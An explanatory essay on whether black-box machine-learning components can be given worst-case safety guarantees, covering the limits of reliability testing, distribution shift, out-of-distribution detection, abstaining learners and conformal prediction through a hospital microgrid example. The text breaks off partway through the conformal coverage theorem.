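# Can black-box AI be given worst-case guarantees for safety-critical use?

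## What a worst-case guarantee is and why learned components lack one

A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement about a system that holds for every input or situation in a stated class, even the least favourable. Designers of conventional algorithms and controllers routinely prove such statements. Machine-learned components, which get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, usually come without them. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "challenging open question" whether black-box AI tools can be given guarantees that would allow their use in safety-critical applications. The paper studies online optimisation, the theory of making decisions one after another without knowing the future, and proposes surrounding the learned tool with an algorithm that has a proven worst-case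 guarantee.

Take a small power grid that serves a hospital campus, with a few diesel generators, some solar panels and a battery. Every hour someone has to decide which generators run and how hard. Running them burns fuel, and starting or stopping one costs money too, so a good schedule looks ahead. A neural network trained on years of demand and weather may well do this more cheaply than a hand-written rule. (Rutten and colleagues ran their own experiments on a problem of this kind, which engineers call microgrid dispatch.)

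The network is a black box to its operators, who feed in forecasts and get back a schedule with no usable account of how the network produced it. The schedule also lacks uncertainty quantification, a statement of how likely it is to be wrong, or how wrong it might be. A schedule for a storm unlike anything in the records therefore has the same format as one for an ordinary Tuesday and looks just as reliable. Such a storm is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Under distribution shift, a learned scheduler can do arbitrarily worse than a conventional one.

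The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as engineered systems whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Its examples include power grid control, flight control and reactor shutdown. The committee adds that no system is perfectly safe. It considers a system safe if its risk, a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, stays below a level that society tolerates. Ways to meet that standard include proving a worst-case guarantee and achieving a very low failure rate.

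An uncertainty estimate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a worst-case bound, although Rutten and colleagues attribute the missing bound to the lack of such an estimate. A rule that keeps every generator running all the time has no uncertainty estimate, yet its highest possible fuel bill is easy to calculate. A network's error bars could be right on average without limiting how badly it performs in its worst hour.

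### Kinds of guarantee

A guarantee about the grid can hold for every input in a stated set, or only with a stated probability. "Actual demand will fall inside the predicted range in 95 percent of hours" is probabilistic. The other 5 percent of hours could all fall in one stormy week, and the guarantee normally depends on future hours resembling past ones. "For any demand up to five megawatts, supply will meet demand" is a worst-case guarantee and has neither weakness, but it doesn't cover demand of six megawatts. The set of situations covered is part of the guarantee, and narrowing it can make the guarantee easy to prove but nearly useless.

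A worst-case guarantee can limit cost without ruling out unsafe states. Rutten and colleagues bound the competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio between an algorithm's cost and the lowest cost achievable in hindsight. If the best possible schedule for a day would have cost $1,000 and the ratio is 3, the operators pay at most $3,000. A hospital instead wants a guarantee that the grid will never enter a forbidden state such as a blackout. The cost bound excludes blackouts only if someone has assigned them a high enough cost. Rutten and colleagues do allow infinite costs, so a finite ratio rules out any schedule whose cost is infinite in the current hour, provided some acceptable schedule exists. But their model also allows a move from any schedule to any other in a single step, at a cost. Real generators need time to warm up, so a schedule that is acceptable at five o'clock can leave no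 way to meet peak demand at six.

A guarantee can cover a whole system or only its learned component. The National Academies report that a leading image classifier labels 97 percent of pictures correctly on the standard ImageNet test, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough. The 97 percent comes from a 2019 network and treats every wrong label as an error, harmful or not, whereas the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ counts catastrophes per hour of flight. Still, an error rate ten times lower than the classifier's would be about three million times the baseline, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. It advises designing systems that reach the target even though their learned parts do not, for instance by adding radar that works when the camera fails. Similarly, on a power grid, a protective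 relay or a reserve generator under simple automatic control can keep the power on when a neural network produces a bad schedule. The guarantee then belongs to the whole system, not to the neural network.

Some writers use "guarantee" more loosely. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) uses "performance guarantee" to mean enough reliability to deploy a model without regular human oversight, and calls for both accuracy and the same output whenever the input is the same. Both would help operators, but repeatability is no substitute for a worst-case bound, because a network can make the same dangerous mistake every time.

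### Why no finite set of tests settles the worst case

Suppose the operators test the network on a million past and simulated hours, and every schedule it produces is good. Call the function the network computes *f*. Let *g* be a function that matches *f* on those million inputs but shuts down every generator on some other input. Every test gives the same result for *g* as for *f*, yet *g* can black out the grid. The test results alone therefore cannot establish that *f* never will.

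Choosing each test input based on earlier answers does not solve this problem, because *g* would have given the same answers and the tester would have picked the same inputs. *g* can itself be a neural network, since ordinary network architectures can represent a spike as narrow as one likes. Failures roughly like this also occur in practice. The National Academies describe a 2018 case in which researchers put a few well-chosen stickers on stop signs and a vision model classified them as speed-limit signs.

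The argument fails if the tests cover every input, which is feasible for a component with few possible inputs but not for the scheduler. If thirty numbers describe the state of the grid, and ten levels are enough for each, there are 10³⁰ distinct inputs, and a billion tests a second would take about thirty trillion years. The argument also fails if the tester knows something about the function beyond its outputs. For example, if there is a proved limit on how fast the output can change, one good test can cover a small neighbourhood around the tested input. Getting that knowledge generally requires examining the component's internals, and even with it, ten test points for each of the thirty numbers would still require 10³⁰ tests.

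All this also applies to conventional software tested only from outside, but engineers can read conventional code and compare it with a written specification, a precise statement of what counts as correct. The National Academies observe that for a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification. They define what the network should do in those cases, and its behaviour in all other cases depends on how it generalises.

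### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Random testing supports statements about probability, and a low enough probability of failure might do in place of a worst-case proof. For commercial aircraft, that probability has to be very low. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) quote the requirement that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which comes to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The rate has to be this low because fleets are large. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights by the time they wrote. If a fleet logs 100 million hours at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the expected number of failures from any one such condition is 0.1.

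If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). After *n* failure-free hours, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on λ is the rate at which this chance is 5 percent. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / *n*, or about 3/*n*. Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

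Two papers from 1993 made this a standard argument in software engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) took a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, and calculated that seeing even one failure would take 1.14 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with ten thousand copies. They then considered ways to shorten the testing, including repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the fitted trend reached the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those faults would by itself take about 340,000 years. The problem is worse for a retrained network than for a repaired program, because retraining can change the network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure.

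Redundancy is the other way to reduce the testing needed. If three separately written versions of a program vote, and each fails once in a million executions, the chance of two failing together would be about 3 × 10⁻¹² if their failures were independent. At one execution a second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly figure could lie anywhere between zero and about 10⁻². Testing for independence at that level takes as long as testing the whole system. Independence did not hold in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and made far more coincident errors than independent failures would produce. Networks trained on the same data seem, if anything, more likely to fail on the same inputs.

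Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a broader survey of evidence, including tests and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that each kind of evidence had limits, and that all of it together could fall short by several orders of magnitude. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they found the message still valid but objected to readers who had attributed to them a fixed numerical limit such as 10⁻⁴. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence anyone can collect about it.

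That correction matters for the hospital grid because its scheduler handles only one input an hour, while an aircraft's flight control software handles ten or more a second and so has tens of thousands of chances to fail in an hour of flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing a system with one input an hour to their target would take 32 years instead of a million. For the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 percent confidence, three billion simulated decisions at the same speed would occupy one computer for nine and a half years, or a hundred computers for about five weeks. That is practical, but it gives confidence only about the simulator's hours. The result carries over to the real grid only if the simulator is right about events that occur once in 100,000 years and something judges each schedule correctly. Littlewood and Strigini had noticed in 2011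 that cheap computing had relaxed the limit on test length, and that the new bottleneck was trust in the test harness and in whatever decides which outputs are correct.

### What prior evidence can and cannot replace

The calculation so far leaves out anything known before the test. Engineers usually know something, and in many industries they present it in a safety case, a structured argument that uses design, analysis and test results to support a claim that the risk is acceptable. The natural objection to Butler and Finelli is that the calculation should include this evidence.

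Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how many fatality-free miles a self-driving car would need to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the usual calculation requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a partial belief that an assessor can defend and computes the least favourable conclusion consistent with it. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts with 10 percent confidence needs 476 million.

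The mechanism is simple. In the least favourable case, the 90 percent sits on a car that just meets the goal and the other 10 percent on one just worse than the claimed bound. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence means 19 to 1. The clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, and the miles needed are the logarithm of that factor divided by the difference between the two failure rates. The same formula applied to aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour, with a prior belief that the true rate is 10⁻¹¹ or better, gives these figures:

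| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.2 billion | 590,000 |
| 50 percent | 3.0 billion | 340,000 |
| 90 percent | 0.75 billion | 86,000 |
| 94 percent | 0.19 billion | 22,000 |
| 95 percent | none | none |

Prior evidence helps by a factor of about four, until it abruptly becomes sufficient by itself. At this level of reliability, feasible testing adds almost nothing, so the claim depends on the argument made before testing.

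Rushby and colleagues defend certification practice in aviation on similar grounds. Scrutiny of requirements and code gives some confidence that software has no faults at all of the relevant kind. If that probability is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* flights without failure is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

where *q* is the chance of failure per flight if the software does have a fault. The first term does not shrink as *n* grows. With *p* at 0.99, the fleet has at least a 99 percent chance of a clean lifetime, however long. Flight tests then have to cover only the remaining doubt, and only for the first months of a small fleet, after which those months of service count as evidence for the next, larger step. The authors offered this as a theory that still needed testing against what certifiers believe and what the numbers bear out.

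The theory is of little use for the network itself, because nobody can assign a probability of 0.99 to the absence of faults in a component that is known to make errors and lacks a complete specification. Zhao and colleagues instead place their prior confidence in relatively simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify those by established methods. So the reply is sound, but it mostly supports trust in the subsystems around the black box.

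*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when test runs may influence one another, an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as failure-free runs accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs which record a failure without its type can lead even an assessor who is trying to be cautious to make dangerously optimistic claims. On the grid, one type of failure would be starting a generator needlessly, and another would be not having a generator available when the hospital needed it.

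Evidence also loses value when the setting changes. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car with 69 million clean miles in one city moves to another. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new city is no more dangerous, supporting the same claim there takes another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it takes another 170 million.

Proofs are open to the same kind of doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as systems whose safety assessments were badly wrong. In their example, a proof puts the chance of an accident per mission at one in a million, and one has 90 percent confidence in the proof. If the proof is wrong, the worst case is a certain accident, so the risk one can vouch for is about one in ten. They add that safe operation then lowers this figure towards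 the proved one. A worst-case guarantee is therefore only as credible as the case for its assumptions, which differ considerably between methods.

### Routes to a guarantee

A detector can watch for conditions unlike the training data and warn operators that past performance is no longer a reliable guide. Statistical methods can give each forecast a range with a proven probability of containing the true value. An advice-taking algorithm can follow the network's schedule while it does well and cap the total cost when it does badly. A monitor can hand control to a trusted controller while that controller can still prevent a blackout. This requires that a safe action exists and that the monitor can tell when to act. A checker can test each proposed schedule against the grid's physical limits before anyone carries it out, however the network produced it. Verification tools can analyze the network's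 internals and prove properties of its function for every input in a region. Regulators can accept evidence about how developers built and assessed a component instead of direct proof that it will not fail.

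## How distribution shift breaks a learned component and how far it can be detected

A detector needs a definition of "resemble" if it is to warn operators when conditions no longer resemble the training data. Let *x* be an input to the component, such as a forecast of weather and demand, and let *y* be the correct answer, called the label. The training data come from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) and the data in use from Q(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. P(*x*, *y*) can be factored as P(*x*)P(*y* | *x*), the frequency of each input times the chance of each answer given that input, or as P(*y*)P(*x* | *y*). The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

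### Types of shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so Q(*x*) ≠ P(*x*), but the correct answer to any given input stays the same, so Q(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*). *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learned to find abnormal lung scans from images taken before 2019. A scan showing COVID-19 is abnormal by the old standard, but the training data contained no such scans.

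Under label shift, Q(*y*) ≠ P(*y*) but Q(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *y*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 7.1 percent of patient encounters at a health system in Oregon and 2.2 percent at one in Cleveland. If an alarm caught 60 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 6 percent of other patients, 43 percent of its alerts would be correct in Oregon and 18 percent in Cleveland, even if septic patients looked the same in both places.

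Under concept shift, Q(*y* | *x*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*), so the same input can now have a different correct answer. For example, hospitals have used several definitions of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the current version of the Epic sepsis model was trained on one of them, Sepsis-3. If a hospital adopts another definition, the correct label for some patients changes even though their charts stay the same.

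A component can also cause the shift itself, because its decisions affect later data. Q then depends on the component, so nobody can sample from Q before deployment. Suppose the hospital grid's scheduler drains the battery further each evening than the human operators used to. The grid then spends its nights in states that are rare in the records, where the scheduler is more likely to make further mistakes. Researchers who train systems to copy an expert's actions call this compounding error. Retraining on data the component has affected can make the effect permanent. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, and the next version of the model learns that the warning signs were harmless.

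### How much error a shift can add

The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of cases. One such set is *B*, the cases that the component gets wrong. Its error rate is P(*B*) on old data and Q(*B*) on new data, which gives

error on new data ≤ error on old data + TV(P, Q).

With 1 percent error on old data and a distance of 0.05, the error on new data is at most 6 percent. The shift reaches this bound if all the probability it adds goes to cases the component gets wrong and all the probability it removes comes from cases the component got right. A plausible shift can come close to the bound. If a new kind of storm that the scheduler always mishandles replaces 5 percent of hours at random, the error rate is 5.95 percent, slightly below the bound because some of the replaced hours were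 ones the scheduler already got wrong.

The bound is of little use for a target of 10⁻⁹, because the distance would itself have to be around 10⁻⁹. Operators also can't measure the distance in general. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples do not give an accurate estimate of total variation between arbitrary distributions. Even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

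Ben-David and colleagues replace total variation with a quantity that samples can estimate. They fix a class *H* of possible decision rules and ask how much the rate of disagreement between two rules in *H* can change from old data to new. Call the largest such change *D*. It is never larger than the total variation distance between the inputs, and operators can approximate it without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. For every rule *h* in *H*,

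error on new data ≤ error on old data + *D* + λ,

where λ is the lowest value that any single rule in *H* achieves for its old error plus its new error.

The proof compares *h* with that best joint rule, *h*\*. The error rate of *h* on new data is at most the rate at which the two rules disagree there plus the error rate of *h*\* there. Their disagreement rate on new data is at most *D* higher than on old data, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. The error rate of *h* on new data is therefore at most its error rate on old data, plus *D*, plus λ, which is the sum of the error rates of *h*\* on old and new data.

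Estimating *D* from samples adds another term, which depends on the VC dimension of *H*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules in *H* can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10, a million unlabelled inputs from each setting and 95 percent confidence, the paper's formula adds 6.9 percentage points. Neural networks usually have far larger VC dimensions.

More data would shrink that term but would not help with λ, which includes an error rate in the new setting and so can't be estimated without labels from there. In an extreme concept shift, the inputs could be distributed exactly as before while every correct yes-or-no answer reverses. The old error is still 1 percent and *D* is zero, yet the network is now wrong 99 percent of the time. Any rule's error rates in the old and new settings add up to 100 percent, so λ is 1 and the bound is true but uninformative.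 No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish this case from one with no shift. In practice researchers assume that λ is small, as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) acknowledges. If operators had enough labels from the new setting to estimate λ, they could measure the network's error there directly and would hardly need the bound.

### Measured failures

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested it on the records of about 38,000 hospital stays. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. At the alert threshold they examined,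 the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several such external tests.

Distribution shift accounts for only part of that gap. In their 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues list three likely causes: poor generalisation between hospitals, nonclinical outcome labels, and the use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on it can score well without giving early warning.

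Epic's second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The first version ran silently in the background on the same patients. The new version did better everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84, but the results still varied between sites:

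| Health system | AUROC, version 2 | Alert score that catches 60 percent of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 percent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 percent |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25 percent |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20 percent |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. The study's accuracy figures also exclude sepsis patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's early scores for them. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Local retuning helps, but it needs labelled records from the new setting, which a hospital facing an unfamiliar disease would lack.

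Drone racing is a cleaner example because the task stayed the same and only the surroundings changed. The National Academies describe a drone controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the controller. The committee mentions similar results in car racing games. The humans presumably slowed down somewhat on the new track too, but far less than the controller did.

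### How a detector works, and how long it takes

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch from the training period, using a statistic that grows as the batches diverge. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative frequency curves of a single variable. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many smooth functions across the two batches and can handle several variables at once. Operators can also train a classifier on part of the data to tell old inputs from new, then check whether it beats chance on the rest. To set the alarm threshold, they shuffle the "old" and "new" tags many times and record how large the statistic gets by chance. A threshold that only 1 percent of shuffles exceed gives a false alarm in about 1 percent of tests. This assumes that the inputs are independent, but weather is correlated from one hour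 to the next, so real grids need longer batches or a shuffling method that accounts for the correlation.

Collecting a batch takes time. Suppose that 5 percent of hours normally have some unusual feature, such as a steep fall in solar output, and that a shift raises this to 10 percent. Detecting the change nine times in ten, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, requires a batch of about 320 hours, or roughly two weeks. If the share jumps to 50 percent, nine hours are enough. Checking more often shortens the wait but adds chances for a false alarm. A test on day-long batches cannot raise an alarm about an unfamiliar three-hour storm before the storm ends.

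Out-of-distribution detectors avoid the wait by scoring each input separately. The score might be the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer, or the distance from the input to the nearest training example. Operators set a threshold using familiar data and treat anything beyond it as unfamiliar. If the threshold flags 5 percent of ordinary hours, the grid gets 438 false alarms a year. If operators relax it to flag only one ordinary hour in a thousand, false alarms fall to about nine a year, but more unfamiliar inputs get through.

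Such monitors can be useful without a guarantee. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) describes one that needs only unlabelled inputs. In tests on texts about climate change, its readings closely tracked the model's errors up to six years ahead (a rank correlation of 0.90). Withholding answers when the monitor raised an alarm cut errors by 28 percent, which is a real gain but far too small to reach aviation's failure rates.

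Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that the limit on finite testing extends to statistical checks made before deployment, such as accuracy and calibration. If an input variable is always zero in the test data, none of these checks can show how a model will use it. A monitor on live inputs can at least detect when the variable is no longer zero.

### Why no detector works for every kind of unfamiliar input

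In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether a detector trained only on familiar data can work in general. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They prove that no such algorithm exists if unfamiliar inputs may overlap with familiar ones.

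To see why, suppose the scheduler's unfamiliar inputs are readings from a faulty sensor that look like mild spring days. If they are common enough, the best detector rejects mild spring days. If they look like frosty mornings instead, it rejects frosty mornings. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to produce the same detector for both, and that detector cannot reject every kind of ordinary day.

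The problem remains even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. The records may contain hours at 20.1 and 20.3 degrees without establishing whether an hour at 20.2 is familiar. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. That number is always finite in a digital system, but for the hospital grid it was already 10³⁰ with coarse rounding, so the theorem is of little practical help. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. Their positive results cover narrower settings, such as images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training set.

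Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. Even without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection can be impossible for an algorithm that may use any kind of detector and take as many samples as the particular distribution requires. They also showed that detection is possible if the two kinds of input are known to be at least a distance τ apart. The detector then accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. No unfamiliar input is that close, so the detector never accepts one, and a small training set only causes more false alarms. Detection is also possible if the two kinds of input don't overlap and at least one kind has a smoothly varying density.

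The minimum distance gives a worst-case guarantee, but it is an assumption about unseen data that the training set cannot confirm. With thirty input variables, many ordinary hours may also have no close match in the records, so false alarms could be frequent. The guarantee covers only whether an input is novel, so an accepted input can still get a wrong schedule, and a rejected one might have got a good one.

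### Guarantees for a learner that may abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues designed a learner that may decline to answer, and it only has to avoid wrong answers, not identify unfamiliar inputs as such. It takes *n* labelled examples from the old setting and *n* unlabelled inputs from the new one, and produces a rule *h* and a set *S* of inputs. It uses *h* on inputs in *S* and abstains on the rest.

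Their algorithm, Rejectron, first fits *h* to the training labels. It then searches the same class of rules for one that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees with it on a large share of the new inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree, and it repeats the search until it finds no more. This works because the true rule is also in that class. If *h* were wrong on many of the new inputs still in *S*, the true rule would meet both conditions, and the search would not have ended.

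With probability 1 − δ, the chance that a new input is both accepted and answered wrongly is at most 2ε, and the chance of abstaining on an old input is at most ε, where

ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

and *d* is the VC dimension. There is no restriction on how the new inputs differ from the old. For *d* = 10, a million examples of each kind and 95 percent confidence, ε is 3.4 percent, so at most 6.8 percent of new inputs are accepted and answered wrongly. At one input an hour, though, a million inputs take 114 years to collect. With one year of hourly data the bound on wrong answers is 61 percent. A better algorithm would not change this much, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of examples has to grow in proportion to *d*/ε². For ε = 10⁻⁹, 1/ε² is 10¹⁸.

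The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including those the learner declines to answer. If the learner accepts only a tenth of new inputs, a bound of 6.8 percent allows 68 percent of its answers to be wrong. The learner may also abstain very often, because its abstention rate on new data is limited only to the rate on old data plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the distributions don't overlap, that distance is 1, and the learner could abstain on every new input.

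The guarantee assumes that the labelling rule is the same in both settings, which excludes concept shift, and that it belongs to the known class. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of the data, no learner can in general keep errors and abstentions together below the order of √η, which is about 10 percent when η is 1 percent. The learner also needs its batch of new inputs before it chooses *S*. Without that batch, an adversary who found one input that *h* gets wrong could submit it repeatedly, and each copy would look ordinary by itself. In tests on handwritten letters, most of the inputs that a related algorithm rejected were repeated ones like these, or capital letters when the training set had only lower-case ones.

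Each round of Rejectron also has to find the best-fitting rule in a class, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives fast algorithms that make a coarser decision. The learner either rejects the whole batch of new inputs or accepts it and returns a rule with error at most ε. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner must accept with high probability.

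One of their methods compares the averages of the input variables, and of products of up to *k* of them, between the two settings. If any differ noticeably, it rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training labels. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is about the same in both settings when enough of the compared averages match.

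The method makes no assumption about the new inputs, but the training inputs must follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. The true rule must also be simple, such as a linear threshold or a small decision tree. When no single rule fits both the training data and the new data perfectly, the error bound again includes λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid an error proportional to λ. The basic definition also lets the algorithm reject a batch after any change in the distribution, even a harmless one, so a rejection does not by itself mean that the old rule would fail.

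*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended these results towards practical models with the first efficient accept-or-reject algorithms for neural networks. For a network with one hidden layer of a standard type, the running time grows polynomially. For deeper networks, it grows exponentially in a quantity that doubles with each layer. With five layers, a hundred neurons in the first hidden layer and a target error of 0.1, the exponent is around 160,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. Nobody can run this algorithm on a network of that size, though the result does not rule out a faster one.

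*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) speeds up learners that abstain on individual inputs and gives sharper error bounds when labels drift too. By abstaining more, the learner can reduce the part of the bound that depends on the old data, but not the part equal to the best joint rule's error on the new data.

Some assumption about the training data is unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the training distribution can be anything, rejecting whole batches is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs. An efficient algorithm for linear thresholds would therefore also solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory that most researchers believe is intractable. But if the learner can request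 correct answers to inputs it chooses before deployment, the paper gives an efficient algorithm for linear thresholds that needs no assumption about either the training or the deployment distribution. Engineers with a slow but accurate simulator of the grid could supply such answers, though only as far as they trust the simulator.

### What a waiting fallback can rely on

A fallback that takes over only after a shift alarm has to deal with whatever state the grid is in by then. The alarm is useful if the detector's delay plus the reserve generators' start-up time is shorter than the time until supply fails. None of the abstention theorems above covers this, because they treat each input separately and don't account for the consequences of earlier answers.

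In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider decisions made in sequence. Their learner has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in the old setting, but only the situations in the new one. It follows one policy that fits the recordings, checks it at every step against a small set of other policies that fit them equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. Goel and colleagues prove that the learner rarely stops in the old setting and that, until it stops in the new setting, it performs on average almost as well as the expert. These guarantees hold no matter how the new setting's behaviour differs from the old one's.

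The proof leaves out any harm that occurs after the system stops. In the paper's example, a car trained on dry roads meets a blizzard and pulls over, which is fine if there is somewhere safe to do so. A hospital grid has no safe way to stop, because it must supply power during the storm. The method also requires recordings of the expert operating in the new setting, so someone must already have run the grid through similar storms.

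A detector that meets its specification limits only how often things go wrong. A scheduler that is confidently wrong in at most 1 percent of hours can still have 88 bad hours a year. A pure concept shift can cause many more without any alarm, because the inputs look normal. For example, if a contractor replaces a cable with one of half the capacity and nobody updates the scheduler, its schedules overload the cable even though the forecasts it receives look normal. The problem can be detected only from its consequences, which is one argument for monitoring the physical state of the grid instead of the network's inputs.

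Shift alarms also tend to come at the same time, because the events that cause them affect many systems. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the streets. The company halted its service for the day. Carchidi writes that the sudden, widespread failures appear to have overwhelmed Waymo's remote human operators. A fallback sized for the average number of alarms can therefore be far too small when a real shift occurs.

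## Adding uncertainty estimates to a black box

A shift alarm warns operators that conditions have changed, but it doesn't show how far the next forecast could be off. Networks often output a measure of confidence, such as a probability for each possible answer, but it can be badly wrong. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn any such measure, even a poor one, into a set of answers with a proven chance of containing the true one. It treats the network as a black box and needs only past cases with known answers.

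### From a score to a prediction set

Suppose a network forecasts the hospital's electricity demand an hour ahead, and let *f*(*x*) be its forecast for input *x*. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

1. Choose a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that grows as the answer *y* agrees less with the network's output. The simplest choice is the size of the forecast error, |*y* − *f*(*x*)|.
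2. Compute the score for each of *n* past hours that played no part in training. These hours are the calibration set.
3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold *q*.
4. For a new input *x*, return every answer *y* whose score is at most *q*. Here, this prediction set is the range from *f*(*x*) − *q* to *f*(*x*) + *q*.

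With 999 calibration hours and an error rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 0.6 megawatts and the forecast is 4 megawatts, the range runs from 3.4 to 4.6 megawatts.

Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The theorem states that

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1),

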